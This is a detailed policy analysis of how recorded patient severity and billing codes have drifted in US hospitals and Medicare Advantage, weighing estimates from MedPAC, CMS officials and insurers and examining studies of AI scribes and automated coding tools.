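The same argument came up again a decade later. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021) reported that stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between fiscal 2014 and 2019, while total stays fell by 5%. In 2019, 54% of the stays at the highest level reached it because of only one diagnosis.

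The inspector general argued that sicker patients should stay longer, but the average stay at the highest severity level fell from 6.9 days to 6.4. This alone is weak evidence that recording changed, because hospitals may have learned to discharge patients sooner. The evidence is stronger because stays also became shorter at the middle level (4.7 days to 4.3) and the lowest (3.3 to 3.0), while the average for all stays fell only from 5.1 days to 4.9. Reclassification produces this pattern because a patient who is among the sickest at the middle level will be among the healthiest at the top level. Moving that patient up lowers both averages without changing anyone's care.

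The inspector general did not estimate how much of the increase came from coding. The inspector general recommended that CMS review suspicious stays, but CMS declined. HFMA (2021), an association for hospital finance staff, reported that the American Hospital Association also rejected the inspector general's conclusions because they did not account for more complex care.

In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of that growth came from changes in coding. They used about 38 million stays, covering all insurers, at 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. For each type of stay, they fitted a model to the 2011 records to predict whether the hospital would code a stay at the highest level, given the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses and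 length of stay, and the hospital's own habits. They then applied the model to later patients to estimate how many stays hospitals would have coded at the highest level under their 2011 habits.

The actual number rose 41%, from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019. The model predicted a 13% rise, to 19.4. The difference of 4.8 is about two thirds of the actual rise. This difference raised DRG payment weights in 2019 by 1.7%, which Crespin and colleagues translate into $14.6 billion nationally, including $4.6 billion from Medicare. For the national figures, they assume that the five states resemble the rest of the country. The states differed widely from each other, with additional upcoding ranging from 3.6% of stays in New York to 14.5% in Washington.

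Crespin and colleagues use "upcoding" for any systematic move to a higher severity level, accurate or not, so their estimate covers drift as a whole. They call it an upper bound because patients may have become sicker in ways that billing data do not show, but it could also be too low. Their measure of patients' earlier illnesses, which comes from diagnoses that hospitals record, rose by 14% from 2011 to 2015 and by another 19% from 2016 to 2019. If part of that rise came from fuller recording, the model counted some drift as illness. They also had to assume that upcoding held steady from 2015 to 2016, when hospitals changed to a new set of codes, and they did not count stays that moved to a different basic category.

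Hospitals recorded acute on chronic diastolic heart failure on 2.7% of stays for heart failure and shock in 2016, and on 20.6% in 2019. That rise is too fast to be explained by more patients having the condition. New federal guidance in 2017 explained how to use the codes for the type of heart failure, and hospitals evidently began using them.

The for-profit hospitals' association responded that easier cases have moved to outpatient care. May, in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, calls the result "correct coding" and faults the study for ignoring the shift. The shift is real, and it would raise the average severity of the patients who remain. But Crespin and colleagues counted top-level stays per 1,000 residents, and moving easy cases elsewhere does not add to that count. An older or sicker population would add to it, so the model allows for a 13% increase.

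May also rightly points out that clinical records could have settled the matter. In *Methodologies to Measure Upcoding in Provider Settings*, Levin, Crespin and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and found that most inferred upcoding from coding patterns without comparing the codes with any gold standard. The split between fuller recording and overstatement is therefore much less certain for this decade than for the 1980s. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate by Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, that Medicare's error audits detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent upcoding of hospital care. That is about a seventh of the $4.6 billion, but the comparison is crude because the $650 million is a yearly total and the $4.6 billion is an increase since 2011.

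### How large the drift was, and whether it stopped

The table leaves out the inspector general's two chart audits, which measured the gap in a single period and not a change.

| Period | Method | Total rise | Share due to recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–84 | Bills and discharge abstracts, with coding as the remainder | Case-mix index up 8.4% | About three quarters |
| 1986–87 | Re-abstraction of 7,887 charts | Index rise costing $1 billion | About a third, including Grouper changes |
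| 1987–88 | Comparison with a consistent coding standard | Case-mix index up 3.3% | Half |
| Fiscal 2008 | Same claims under old and new DRGs | No total given; coding added 2.5% | Not estimated |
| 2011–19, five states | 2011 coding habits applied to later patients | Highest-severity stays up 41% | Up to about two thirds |

For records that people wrote, a defensible estimate is that changes in recording accounted for a third to three quarters of a rise in recorded severity. The effect on payments was much smaller. Recording added roughly 1 to 2.5% a year to payments around the two big changes in the payment rules and in the late 1980s. From 2011 to 2019 it added about 0.2% a year, counting only moves to the highest severity level.

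Drift was fastest just after Medicare changed what it paid for, then continued for years at a slower, uneven pace. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission (2023) found that coding intensity in the state's hospitals was still increasing in 2021. When a hospital buys an AI coding tool, its records are therefore probably drifting already, so a rise in severity after the purchase is not enough to show that the tool caused it.

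## Coding intensity: how much sicker Medicare Advantage makes patients look

The hospital studies compared records from before and after a change in payment. Medicare Advantage also allows a comparison within a single year, between its private plans and traditional Medicare. A longer list of diagnoses raises a private plan's payment but brings doctors in traditional Medicare little extra money. If equally healthy people have higher risk scores in private plans, the payment rule is the likely reason. The number and severity of diagnoses recorded for equally healthy patients is usually called coding intensity.

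It is hard to find equally healthy people to compare. Members choose their plans, so the two groups may differ in health. Their risk scores can't show whether they do, because the plans influence those scores.

### Scores for whole counties

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) tracks how the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, across private plans and traditional Medicare combined, changed as private plans gained market share. This avoids comparing the two groups directly.

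Suppose a tenth of the people on Medicare in a county move from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Moving doesn't change anyone's health, so the county's average risk score should stay the same, even if the healthiest people move and the average among those left behind goes up. If the county's average rises by 0.6%, then moving must have raised the scores of those who moved by about 6%.

Geruso and Layton found that private plan members had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Physician-owned plans had the highest figures, according to UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). This makes sense, because insurers gain from diagnoses that only doctors can record, and doctors who own the insurer share that gain.

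The design assumes that the health of a county's residents doesn't change for other reasons as plans expand. If plans grew fastest where people were getting sicker, the estimate would be too high. The estimate would also include the effect of any doctors who began coding more fully for all their patients, including those in traditional Medicare. The data are also more than a decade old.

### MedPAC's calculation

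MedPAC publishes a new estimate every year. Its method compares two ratios, and for 2024 the calculation went like this:

1. MedPAC took the average risk score of plan members who had diagnoses on file, which was 1.186. The average in traditional Medicare was 1.028, after MedPAC weighted that group to have the same mix of Medicaid recipients and nursing home residents. The plans' scores were about 15% higher.
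2. It then computed a second score that ignores diagnoses and predicts costs only from age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in a nursing home. Plans can't change these by coding. The averages were 1.004 in private plans and 1.005 in traditional Medicare.
3. It divided the first ratio by the second. Since the two populations looked almost identical on the second score, nearly the whole difference remained, at 15.4%.
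4. It added new members, whose scores don't yet depend on diagnoses and who therefore have a coding intensity of zero. This lowered the figure to 14.7%.
5. It applied the 5.9% deduction that Congress requires: 1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079. After the deduction, scores were still 7.9% too high.

Step 3 attributes to coding everything that the demographic score can't explain. If plan members really are sicker than other people of the same age, sex and income, the method counts their extra illness as coding. This may happen with diabetes, which the survey based on examinations and laboratory tests found to be more common in private plans. If plan members are healthier, the method underestimates coding. When MedPAC added race and the original reason for joining Medicare to the demographic score, the result changed by less than one percentage point.

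MedPAC estimates a coding difference of about 13% for 2021, but other researchers have found larger ones. MedPAC cites a study that applied the same method to different data and found 17.4%, and another that followed people who switched into private plans and found 18.6%. MedPAC's estimate is at the low end, but it includes both correct and false diagnoses, and the calculation can't separate them.

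### How much of the overpayment comes from coding

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion more in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14%. Most of that money has nothing to do with coding. MedPAC attributes $22 billion to coding and $57 billion to favourable selection, the enrolment of people who cost less than their diagnoses predict. Without either effect, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. (KFF gives $28 billion for coding in 2026, but that is MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

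MedPAC measures selection by comparing what people cost in traditional Medicare, before they joined a private plan, with what their risk scores predicted. No plan had yet added to their diagnoses, so coding can't explain a difference. MedPAC then extends the result to later years and to other members. It estimates that plan members in 2023 would have cost 91% as much in traditional Medicare as predicted, so payments based on the prediction were about 10% too high.

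The result is less certain for other members. Once someone joins a plan, nobody can observe what that person would have cost in traditional Medicare, and many members joined as soon as they became eligible, so they have no earlier Medicare claims. MedPAC has to estimate the missing costs from similar people. Even so, selection is probably a larger problem for Medicare's budget than coding intensity.

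### Where the extra diagnoses come from

A plan can start by looking for missing diagnoses in the data it already has. For example, a member who fills insulin prescriptions but has no diabetes diagnosis on file is probably missing one. Some plans send doctors a form that lists such suspected conditions and pay them for each completed form or each diagnosis.

Plans also use chart reviews and health questionnaires called health risk assessments. MedPAC counted the diagnoses that came from one of these sources and had no support from a doctor's visit or hospital stay in the same year. It counted them in groups of related diagnoses, each group with one price.

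| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a diagnosis from this source, 2022 | 12.0 million | 7.7 million |
| Diagnoses from this source | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Diagnoses with no other support that year | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Payments for the unsupported diagnoses, 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

Together they brought plans about $34 billion, which is less than the sum of the two, presumably because some diagnoses appeared in both. They accounted for about half of all coding intensity in 2023. Only about a fifth of the assessment money came from assessments in members' homes, and the rest came from those done during annual wellness visits and introductory examinations.

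A diagnosis that appears only on a questionnaire may be wrong. MedPAC warns that these assessments sometimes rely on the patient's own account and may list a disease the patient no longer has. If the diagnosis is correct, the plan is still collecting money for a condition that nobody treated that year.

Chart reviews added diagnoses in 97% of cases, according to research cited in *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026), a letter from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for lower payments to plans. Reviews could in principle also remove mistaken diagnoses.

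Ownership matters too, as Geruso and Layton's result suggested. When doctors joined corporate primary care practices, the risk scores of their private plan patients rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, according to a working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025) that MedPAC describes. The patients did not use more care, and risk scores computed from their prescriptions did not rise. Patients who had become that much sicker should have needed more treatment, so this is strong evidence that the recording of diagnoses changed.

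### Who loses under a flat deduction

To offset differences in coding, Congress requires CMS to cut every plan's risk scores by the same percentage. CMS cut them by 3.41% in each year from 2010 to 2013. The legal minimum then rose from about 4.9% in 2014 to 5.9% in 2018, where it has stayed. CMS may cut scores by more than the minimum but never has.

A flat deduction is fair only if all plans code alike. For a member who would score 1.000 in traditional Medicare, a plan that records the same diagnoses is paid for a score of 0.941, a loss of 5.9%. A plan has to code 6.3% above traditional Medicare to break even. One that codes 20% above it is paid for a score of 1.129, a gain of nearly 13%.

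Real plans are spread at least that widely. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, coding intensity ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it, and eight of the ten still gained from their coding after the deduction. About half of all the organisations that MedPAC examined had a net loss, but they covered only 16% of members, so most were small. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) found that insurers already differed in 2014, when the eight largest ranged from 3.4% to 12.7%.

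Coding also helps a plan win customers. Each plan bids a price for covering its members, and if the bid is below a benchmark that rises with the members' risk scores, Medicare returns part of the difference as a rebate, which pays for extra benefits such as dental care. MedPAC gives an example of three plans with the same members, who cost $900 a month:

| Plan | Quality rating | Average risk score | Benchmark after risk adjustment | Monthly rebate |
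|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $923 | $15 |
| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $981 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $970 | $49 |

Plan B can offer more than three times the extra benefits of plan A because it recorded more diagnoses. It can even offer slightly more than plan Z, which earned a quality bonus.

CMS could increase the deduction. MedPAC calculates that a 9.3% deduction would cancel the average coding intensity it projects for 2026. A plan would then have to code more than 10% above traditional Medicare to offset the deduction, so plans that don't code intensively would lose more money and have a stronger reason to start.

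A fixed percentage deduction also doesn't adjust as coding intensity grows. The coding intensity left after the deduction rose from 2% in 2016 to 10% in 2023, according to KFF, even though Congress raised the deduction during that period.

MedPAC prefers to remove the sources of the coding difference first. It recommends ignoring diagnoses that appear only on health risk assessments, and says excluding chart reviews would fit the same approach. It would also use two years of diagnoses instead of one, so that a chronic illness still counts if a doctor in traditional Medicare leaves it off one year's claims. For the difference that remains, it suggests a larger deduction for plans that code more intensively. Audits of plans' diagnoses are a separate remedy, because they check for ones the patient's chart doesn't support.

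### Changing what a diagnosis is worth

CMS has also changed the risk model. The new version, V28, determined a third of the risk score in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. It dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to inflate, according to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026).

Angina, a kind of chest pain, no longer raises the payment. The plans that coded most intensively had recorded it 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did. Diabetes still raises the payment, but CMS now pays the same amount for all three levels of severity, so plans gain nothing by moving a patient from one level to another. Plans had recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often.

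MedPAC calculates that fully applying V28 would have reduced coding intensity in 2024 from about 18% to about 9%. The reduction would have been largest for the insurers that coded most. Coding intensity would have fallen by an average of 11.5 percentage points for insurers at 20% to 25% under the old model, but by only 1.6 points for those slightly below traditional Medicare. This makes V28 fairer than a flat deduction, but its effects are still uneven. Three insurers with nearly the same coding intensity under the old model, between 14.5% and 14.9%, would have had 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

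V28 changed how much Medicare pays for recorded diagnoses but did not make the records more accurate. Measured with the old model, coding intensity still grew by 0.7 points between 2023 and 2024.

V28 also explains only part of a large revision that MedPAC made to its own estimate. In March 2025, MedPAC projected a coding intensity of 16.4% for that year. In March 2026, it lowered the figure to 12.5%, for three reasons:

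- Actual V28 scores for 2024 showed that the model reduced coding intensity more than MedPAC had expected. This lowered the estimate by 1.8 points.
- Coding intensity was growing by 0.7 points a year instead of the 1.6 that MedPAC had assumed, which lowered the estimate by another 1.8 points over two years.
- A technical change to the demographic score lowered it by 0.3 points.

So V28 accounts for a little less than half of the revision. The model's full effect is larger, because the projection of 16.4% already allowed for a large reduction. MedPAC now estimates that V28 lowers coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. For 2026, it subtracts the final year's 2.9 points and adds 0.7 for growth, which gives 10.3% before the deduction and about 4% after it.

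The growth rate is the weakest part of this projection, because it comes from only two years, 2023 and 2024. MedPAC had good reason to discard the earlier trend, which included unusual results from the pandemic. But if coding intensity has grown by 1.6 points a year since 2024, the figure for 2026 will be about 12%, or 5.5% after the deduction.

### Why CMS officials found a lower figure

In January 2026, four CMS officials, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, published *An Updated Analysis of Coding Pattern Differences in Medicare Advantage*, which estimated coding intensity at 1.5% to 2% after the 5.9% deduction. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for private plans, soon used the figure to argue against MedPAC. It presented the figure as the real difference in coding between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare and did not mention the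 deduction.

Adler and colleagues explain that the officials applied V28 to records from 2022, two years before CMS began using the model. The result shows what coding intensity would have been that year if V28 had been in force and plans had recorded the same diagnoses. Reversing the deduction gives about 8%, the figure to compare with MedPAC's 10%.

| Estimate | Year and risk model | Before the deduction | After the deduction |
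|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | 2022, old model | 17% | 10% |
| CMS officials | 2022, as if V28 applied | About 8% | 1.5–2% |
| MedPAC | 2026, V28 (projected) | 10% | 4% |

MedPAC and the officials largely agree about 2022. Using MedPAC's method, the officials found the same 17% under the old model, according to Arnold Ventures, and both sides estimate that V28 removes roughly half of it. Their results still differ by about two points, mostly because MedPAC adds 0.7 points a year from 2023 to 2026, or 2.1 in total, while the officials' estimate stops in 2022. KFF also considers the two results consistent.

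For payments in 2026, MedPAC's 4% is therefore the better estimate. The officials' figure assumes that plans don't respond to the new prices, and Adler and colleagues expect that it overstates how much V28 will achieve. MedPAC's projection has a milder version of the same weakness, because its growth rate comes from coding under the old model. Plans may now search harder for the diagnoses that still raise their payments. MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster when CMS introduced an earlier model in 2014 and 2015. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that companies already sell training and AI tools for coding under V28.

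A year earlier, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, had made a different argument in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025). It reasoned that CMS must have rejected MedPAC's estimates because CMS kept the deduction at the legal minimum. But CMS has chosen the minimum every year since Congress set one, whether coding intensity was rising or falling, so the choice is weak evidence of how large coding intensity is.

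### The rules for 2027

CMS's main change for 2027 excludes chart-review diagnoses that are not linked to an encounter. CMS expects this to lower payments by about 1.5%, or $7.12 billion.

The saving could be smaller than 1.5%. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in a comment to CMS that diagnoses from unlinked reviews raised average risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. A saving of 1.5% therefore seems to require that insurers recover only a small part of the money by other means, unless unlinked reviews have become much more important since then. Insurers could, for instance, try harder to find an encounter to link to each diagnosis. In KFF's analysis of 2022 data, unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added, so the rule doesn't affect most of those diagnoses.

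According to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*, CMS will also exclude diagnoses from audio-only visits, but it expects no effect on average payments.

CMS had also proposed to update the risk model with more recent data. It postponed the update to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*. Partly as a result, payments to plans will rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, in 2027. Patil and Schmidt, at Georgetown University, note that the increase is 4.98% with expected growth in risk scores included. CMS therefore expects higher scores to add about 2.5% to payments in one year, even after V28 and the new rule on chart reviews.

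## What AI scribes and coding tools have done to medical records

Medical records were already drifting when AI tools arrived. The severity of illness recorded in hospitals had been rising for decades before any software drafted a note. Doctors had also increasingly billed outpatient visits at higher levels, according to earlier studies cited by Elevance Health, an insurer that analysed these visits from 2006 to 2022. To measure what the tools added, researchers need a comparison group without them to show how much the records would have changed anyway.

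The studies with the best comparison groups took place in outpatient clinics and mainly measured time and productivity. The largest claims about cost concern hospital stays and come from insurers, who analysed billing data without knowing which hospitals used AI.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment is the best protection against comparing unlike clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a scribe called Nabla, or work as usual in a control group. After two months, physicians with Nabla had cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. Physicians with DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Surveys suggested that both scribes reduced burnout.

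None of these outcomes measures coding. The trial also ran for only two months, and physicians used the scribes in about a third of their visits, so it might have missed a change in billing even if it had measured billing. If a scribe raised the billed value of a visit by 6%, the average across all visits would have risen by only 2%.

The physicians reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies (2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale for the two products). But an inaccuracy can lower a bill as easily as raise it, and physicians can correct any they notice before signing.

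A second randomised trial, with 66 practitioners in two states, came closer to addressing the question because professional coders checked whether the coding was accurate. However, coders work from the note, so they would miss anything the scribe had overstated.

### Clinicians with and without a scribe

When scribes are not assigned at random, researchers can measure how clinicians' work changed after they received one, and compare that with the change over the same months among clinicians who had none. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a bad flu season.

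*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. Weekly visits fell by 1.83 among clinicians without a scribe and by 1.47 among those with one. After adjustment, having a scribe was associated with 0.49 more visits a week than expected without one. Clinicians with scribes also spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

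Clinicians' estimated revenue from visits rose by $167 a month. Rotenstein and colleagues calculated revenue by multiplying the number of visits billed at each level by Medicare's 2025 price for that level. The estimate therefore rises if clinicians see more patients or bill the same patients at higher levels.

At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who signed up may have differed from those who didn't, for instance by already planning to take on more patients. The two groups had followed mostly similar trends beforehand, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

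The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was one of the five centres, and a separate study there found a larger effect. Clinicians who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more units a week, in Medicare's measure of physician work, and had 2.8% more visits. Each billed service carries a fixed number of units, and a more complex visit carries more. Insurers did not deny more of these clinicians' claims, but that is only mildly reassuring because insurers, too, usually check the code against the note.

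*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports the largest effect, at a six-hospital network that introduced a scribe made by Abridge. The study used the fact that physicians got access at different times and did not know the exact date in advance, which gives a better comparison than letting clinicians choose. Monthly billing units per physician rose by about 20%. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month, and about three more visits at level 4 or 5.

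Aslim and colleagues explain that a physician's contract typically combines a base salary with a bonus that depends largely on how many of those units the physician accumulates. So the scribe drafts a record that helps determine the pay of the physician who approves it.

Aslim and colleagues conclude that the additional complex visits reflect "care that was actually delivered" rather than coding intensity, because the scribe records each visit more completely. This doesn't follow, because more complete records raise coding intensity even when every word is true. The argument also assumes that the notes are accurate, which nobody can verify from billing units.

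The network kept audio recordings and transcripts for 30 days, and during that time an auditor could have compared a sample of level 4 and 5 notes with the conversations they documented.

### How much of the note the doctor changes

The same study shows that a signed note can be mostly the software's wording. When physicians used an AI draft, they accepted 80 to 90% of its text without changes, and they accepted more as they gained experience. However, they kept the AI note in only 29% of sessions, according to the summary statistics.

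Aslim and colleagues interpret the rising acceptance as physicians learning to work with the scribe. Physicians may also have started checking the drafts less carefully. Acceptance rates alone can't separate these explanations, because physicians leave a draft unchanged both when it is good and when they haven't read it.

Abridge uses a second model to compare each draft with the transcript. This model sorts unsupported statements by how weak the support is and how much harm the error could do, and an automated system then revises or removes them. In Abridge's internal tests, the model caught 97% of fabricated statements, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o caught 82%. This is encouraging, but the number of errors left in real notes also depends on how many the scribe makes. If the scribe made ten errors per 100 notes, a 97% catch rate would leave 0.3 per 100 notes.

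The transcript is also an imperfect standard for checking the note. By Abridge's own benchmarks, its speech recognition gets 12.7% of words wrong and captures 97% of medical terms. The scribe also draws on earlier notes and existing diagnoses in the patient's record, so an old diagnosis can appear in a new note even if nobody mentioned it during the visit. This can be helpful or misleading, depending on whether the patient still has the disease and whether the doctor dealt with it.

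Clinicians compare notes from the old and new versions of Abridge's models without knowing which is which, and the company uses physicians' comments and star ratings to guide further changes. It does not automatically retrain the models on physicians' edits, so any pressure towards notes that bring higher payments would be indirect.

### Visit levels before and after adoption

Trilliant Health found that six health systems billed higher visit levels after adopting AI scribes, but it tracked the trend without a control group. The rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021. Doctors and billing departments would have taken time to learn the new rules, so visit levels could have kept rising for several years without any AI.

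The American Hospital Association lists the changed rules among the reasons for higher coding intensity, and they plausibly explain part of the increase at the six systems. A researcher could estimate how much by comparing the six with similar health systems that worked under the same rules but had no scribes.

### Anaemia after childbirth

The most detailed claim about hospitals comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that together cover about one in three Americans. Its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, studied commercial insurance claims from hospitals from April 2022 to March 2025. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues reported the results in a March 2026 brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*.

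Wennberg and colleagues first measured the share of stays that hospitals coded with a complication or major complication, among all stays whose DRG has more than one severity level. The share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

They then compared coding with treatment for acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia in women who had just given birth. A woman who bleeds heavily during delivery can lose enough red blood cells to become weak, dizzy or short of breath. Hospitals often treat serious cases with a blood transfusion, which shows up reliably in claims. If more women were bleeding heavily, transfusions should have become more common too.

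| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals where recorded anaemia grew by at least 30%** | | |
| Anaemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| **Other hospitals** | | |
| Anaemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, recorded anaemia tripled. For every 100 maternity stays, there were 8.3 more diagnoses and only 0.4 more transfusions.

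One Blue Cross plan examined patients' charts at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays with the anaemia recorded rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. The plan's reviewers, working with an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the cases they audited met established clinical criteria.

This audit is the best evidence of overstatement in any of the research on AI and coding, because the reviewers compared the claims with charts. But the brief does not give the number of cases audited or the criteria. The insurer that conducted the audit had deliberately picked an extreme case, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals.

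The comparison between groups of hospitals has weaknesses too. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by growth in recorded anaemia, which was also what they were measuring, so the hospitals chosen for growth were bound to show it. Some of that growth will be chance, especially as the comparison included hospitals with as few as about 250 maternity stays over three years, or about 20 per quarter. With anaemia recorded in 4% of stays, one or two more diagnoses in a quarter would double or triple such a hospital's rate.

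But chance can't explain the whole pattern. Across all hospitals, not just the fast-growing ones, recorded anaemia rose from 6.8% to 9.3% of maternity stays, while transfusions rose from 1.0% to 1.1%. These totals imply that the fast-growing group handled a little over a quarter of the stays and accounted for nearly all of the increase in recorded anaemia.

Transfusion is also a poor marker of mild anaemia. Doctors commonly treat mild cases with iron or just repeat the blood test, so a hospital that began recording genuine mild cases would report many more diagnoses with hardly any more transfusions. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary for hospital billing staff, notes that this anaemia is a common secondary diagnosis, especially after caesareans. The flat transfusion rate is good evidence that severe bleeding did not triple, but it is little help in judging whether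 the new diagnoses were false.

The hospitals with fast growth had also started at about half the rate of the others. They may have been recording too few cases before, so some of the growth may have been catching up. But by 2025 they were recording the diagnosis 50% more often than the others, so catching up can explain only about half of the rise.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI, so they inferred its role from timing, vendors' press releases, and surveys. In a 2024 federal survey, nearly a third of hospitals said they used generative AI. In a survey of 43 non-profit respondents that autumn, 60% were testing or using AI scribes and 45% were testing or using software that codes without a human coder.

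The timing does not fit AI as the cause of the rise especially well. The brief treats the first year of data as a baseline from before AI was common. Yet in the hospitals with the largest increase in complex stays, the share of such stays had already risen from 46.8% to 50.3% by the end of that year, more than a quarter of the total rise. Something other than widespread AI must have started the rise, even if AI later sped it up.

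The reported changes also compare a spring quarter with a winter one. Among the other hospitals, the share of complex stays tended to be higher in winter, perhaps because of respiratory infections. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2025, the share rose by 2.0 percentage points in those hospitals and by 9.5 in the high-growth group. The difference between the groups is still large when the same quarter is compared, but the general rise of 4.2 points looks partly seasonal.

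Wennberg and colleagues quote one vendor that advertises an additional $13,000 in revenue a year per clinician from its scribe, and another that promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding tool. The five-centre study found a gain of about $2,000 a year per clinician, though it counted only visit fees at Medicare's prices. The advertising shows what hospitals hope to gain from the tools, but not how the tools changed the records.

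Blue Health Intelligence calculated what hospital stays would have cost in 2024–25 if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained as it was in 2022–23, and attributed the difference to coding. This method counts any real increase in illness as coding. On that basis, coding accounted for about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or 1.8 percentage points.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimated that AI-enabled coding might account for about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide, with $663 million of it for hospital stays and the rest for outpatient care. The anaemia diagnoses accounted for only $22 million, so the evidence about treatment covers a tiny part of the money. The period for the $22 million is unclear, because the brief spreads it over the whole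 study while the association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* assigns it to a single year.

### The September analysis

The association published a second analysis in September 2026. The Reuters article *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reported that more intensive coding of hospital stays cost Blue Cross companies an additional $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, or about 70%. These companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 per person a year.

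This time the main example was patients who had major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, hospitals recorded partial blockages of the intestine 55% more often in these patients, and a build-up of acid in the body 33% more often. Anaemia diagnoses rose too, again with no increase in transfusions. Some secondary diagnoses are easy for software to find because, as the association pointed out, they "may be derived from single laboratory values", according to Bot Mutiny's 2026 article on the analysis.

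One abnormal blood result can suggest excess acid, for example, as with the mildly low sodium discussed earlier. But doctors normally diagnose an intestinal blockage from symptoms and scans, so a rise in that diagnosis is harder to blame on software that searches laboratory results. A scribe or coding tool could still have picked it up from a doctor's note.

The percentages would be easier to interpret with the starting rates, because a 55% rise could take a diagnosis from 2% of patients to 3.1%, or from 20% to 31%.

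The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is more cautious about what drives coding intensity than its headlines suggest. Luke Chalker, its head of data science, told CNBC that several factors affect coding intensity and that AI tools were "playing a role", as Bot Mutiny reported. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more for similar care* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president for clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. Hashmi accepted that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely.

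Hashmi's question is a good one, but the March data suggest that one of the two hospitals may have been leaving out diagnoses that the other already recorded, which would be a more favorable explanation for hospitals.

### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It again argues that hospitals are treating older, sicker patients while simpler cases move to outpatient clinics, and says staff validate what the software proposes. It attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker and more complex patients.

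These explanations could reasonably account for a gradual rise in average severity, but they explain the anaemia figures less well. New mothers did not become much older in three years, births did not move out of hospitals in large numbers, and any national health trend should also have affected the hospitals where the rate of diagnosis barely changed. The hospitals' better defence is that their old records were incomplete. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports billing companies' claim that their tools correct years of under-documentation. HFMA (2026) also reported a provider-side expert's view that the March figures reflected more accurate documentation.

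The hospital association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. It cites overpayments to private Medicare plans, a settlement by one insurer in March 2026, and a Massachusetts lawsuit against another in May. It says some insurers tell investors that their members are sicker, then treat the same trend as suspicious when hospitals bill for it.

This is a fair reason to distrust insurers as judges of coding, since they save money when they reject a diagnosis, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular new mother had anaemia. Hospitals can overstate how ill their patients are, insurers can do the same with their members, and the payment rules encourage both.

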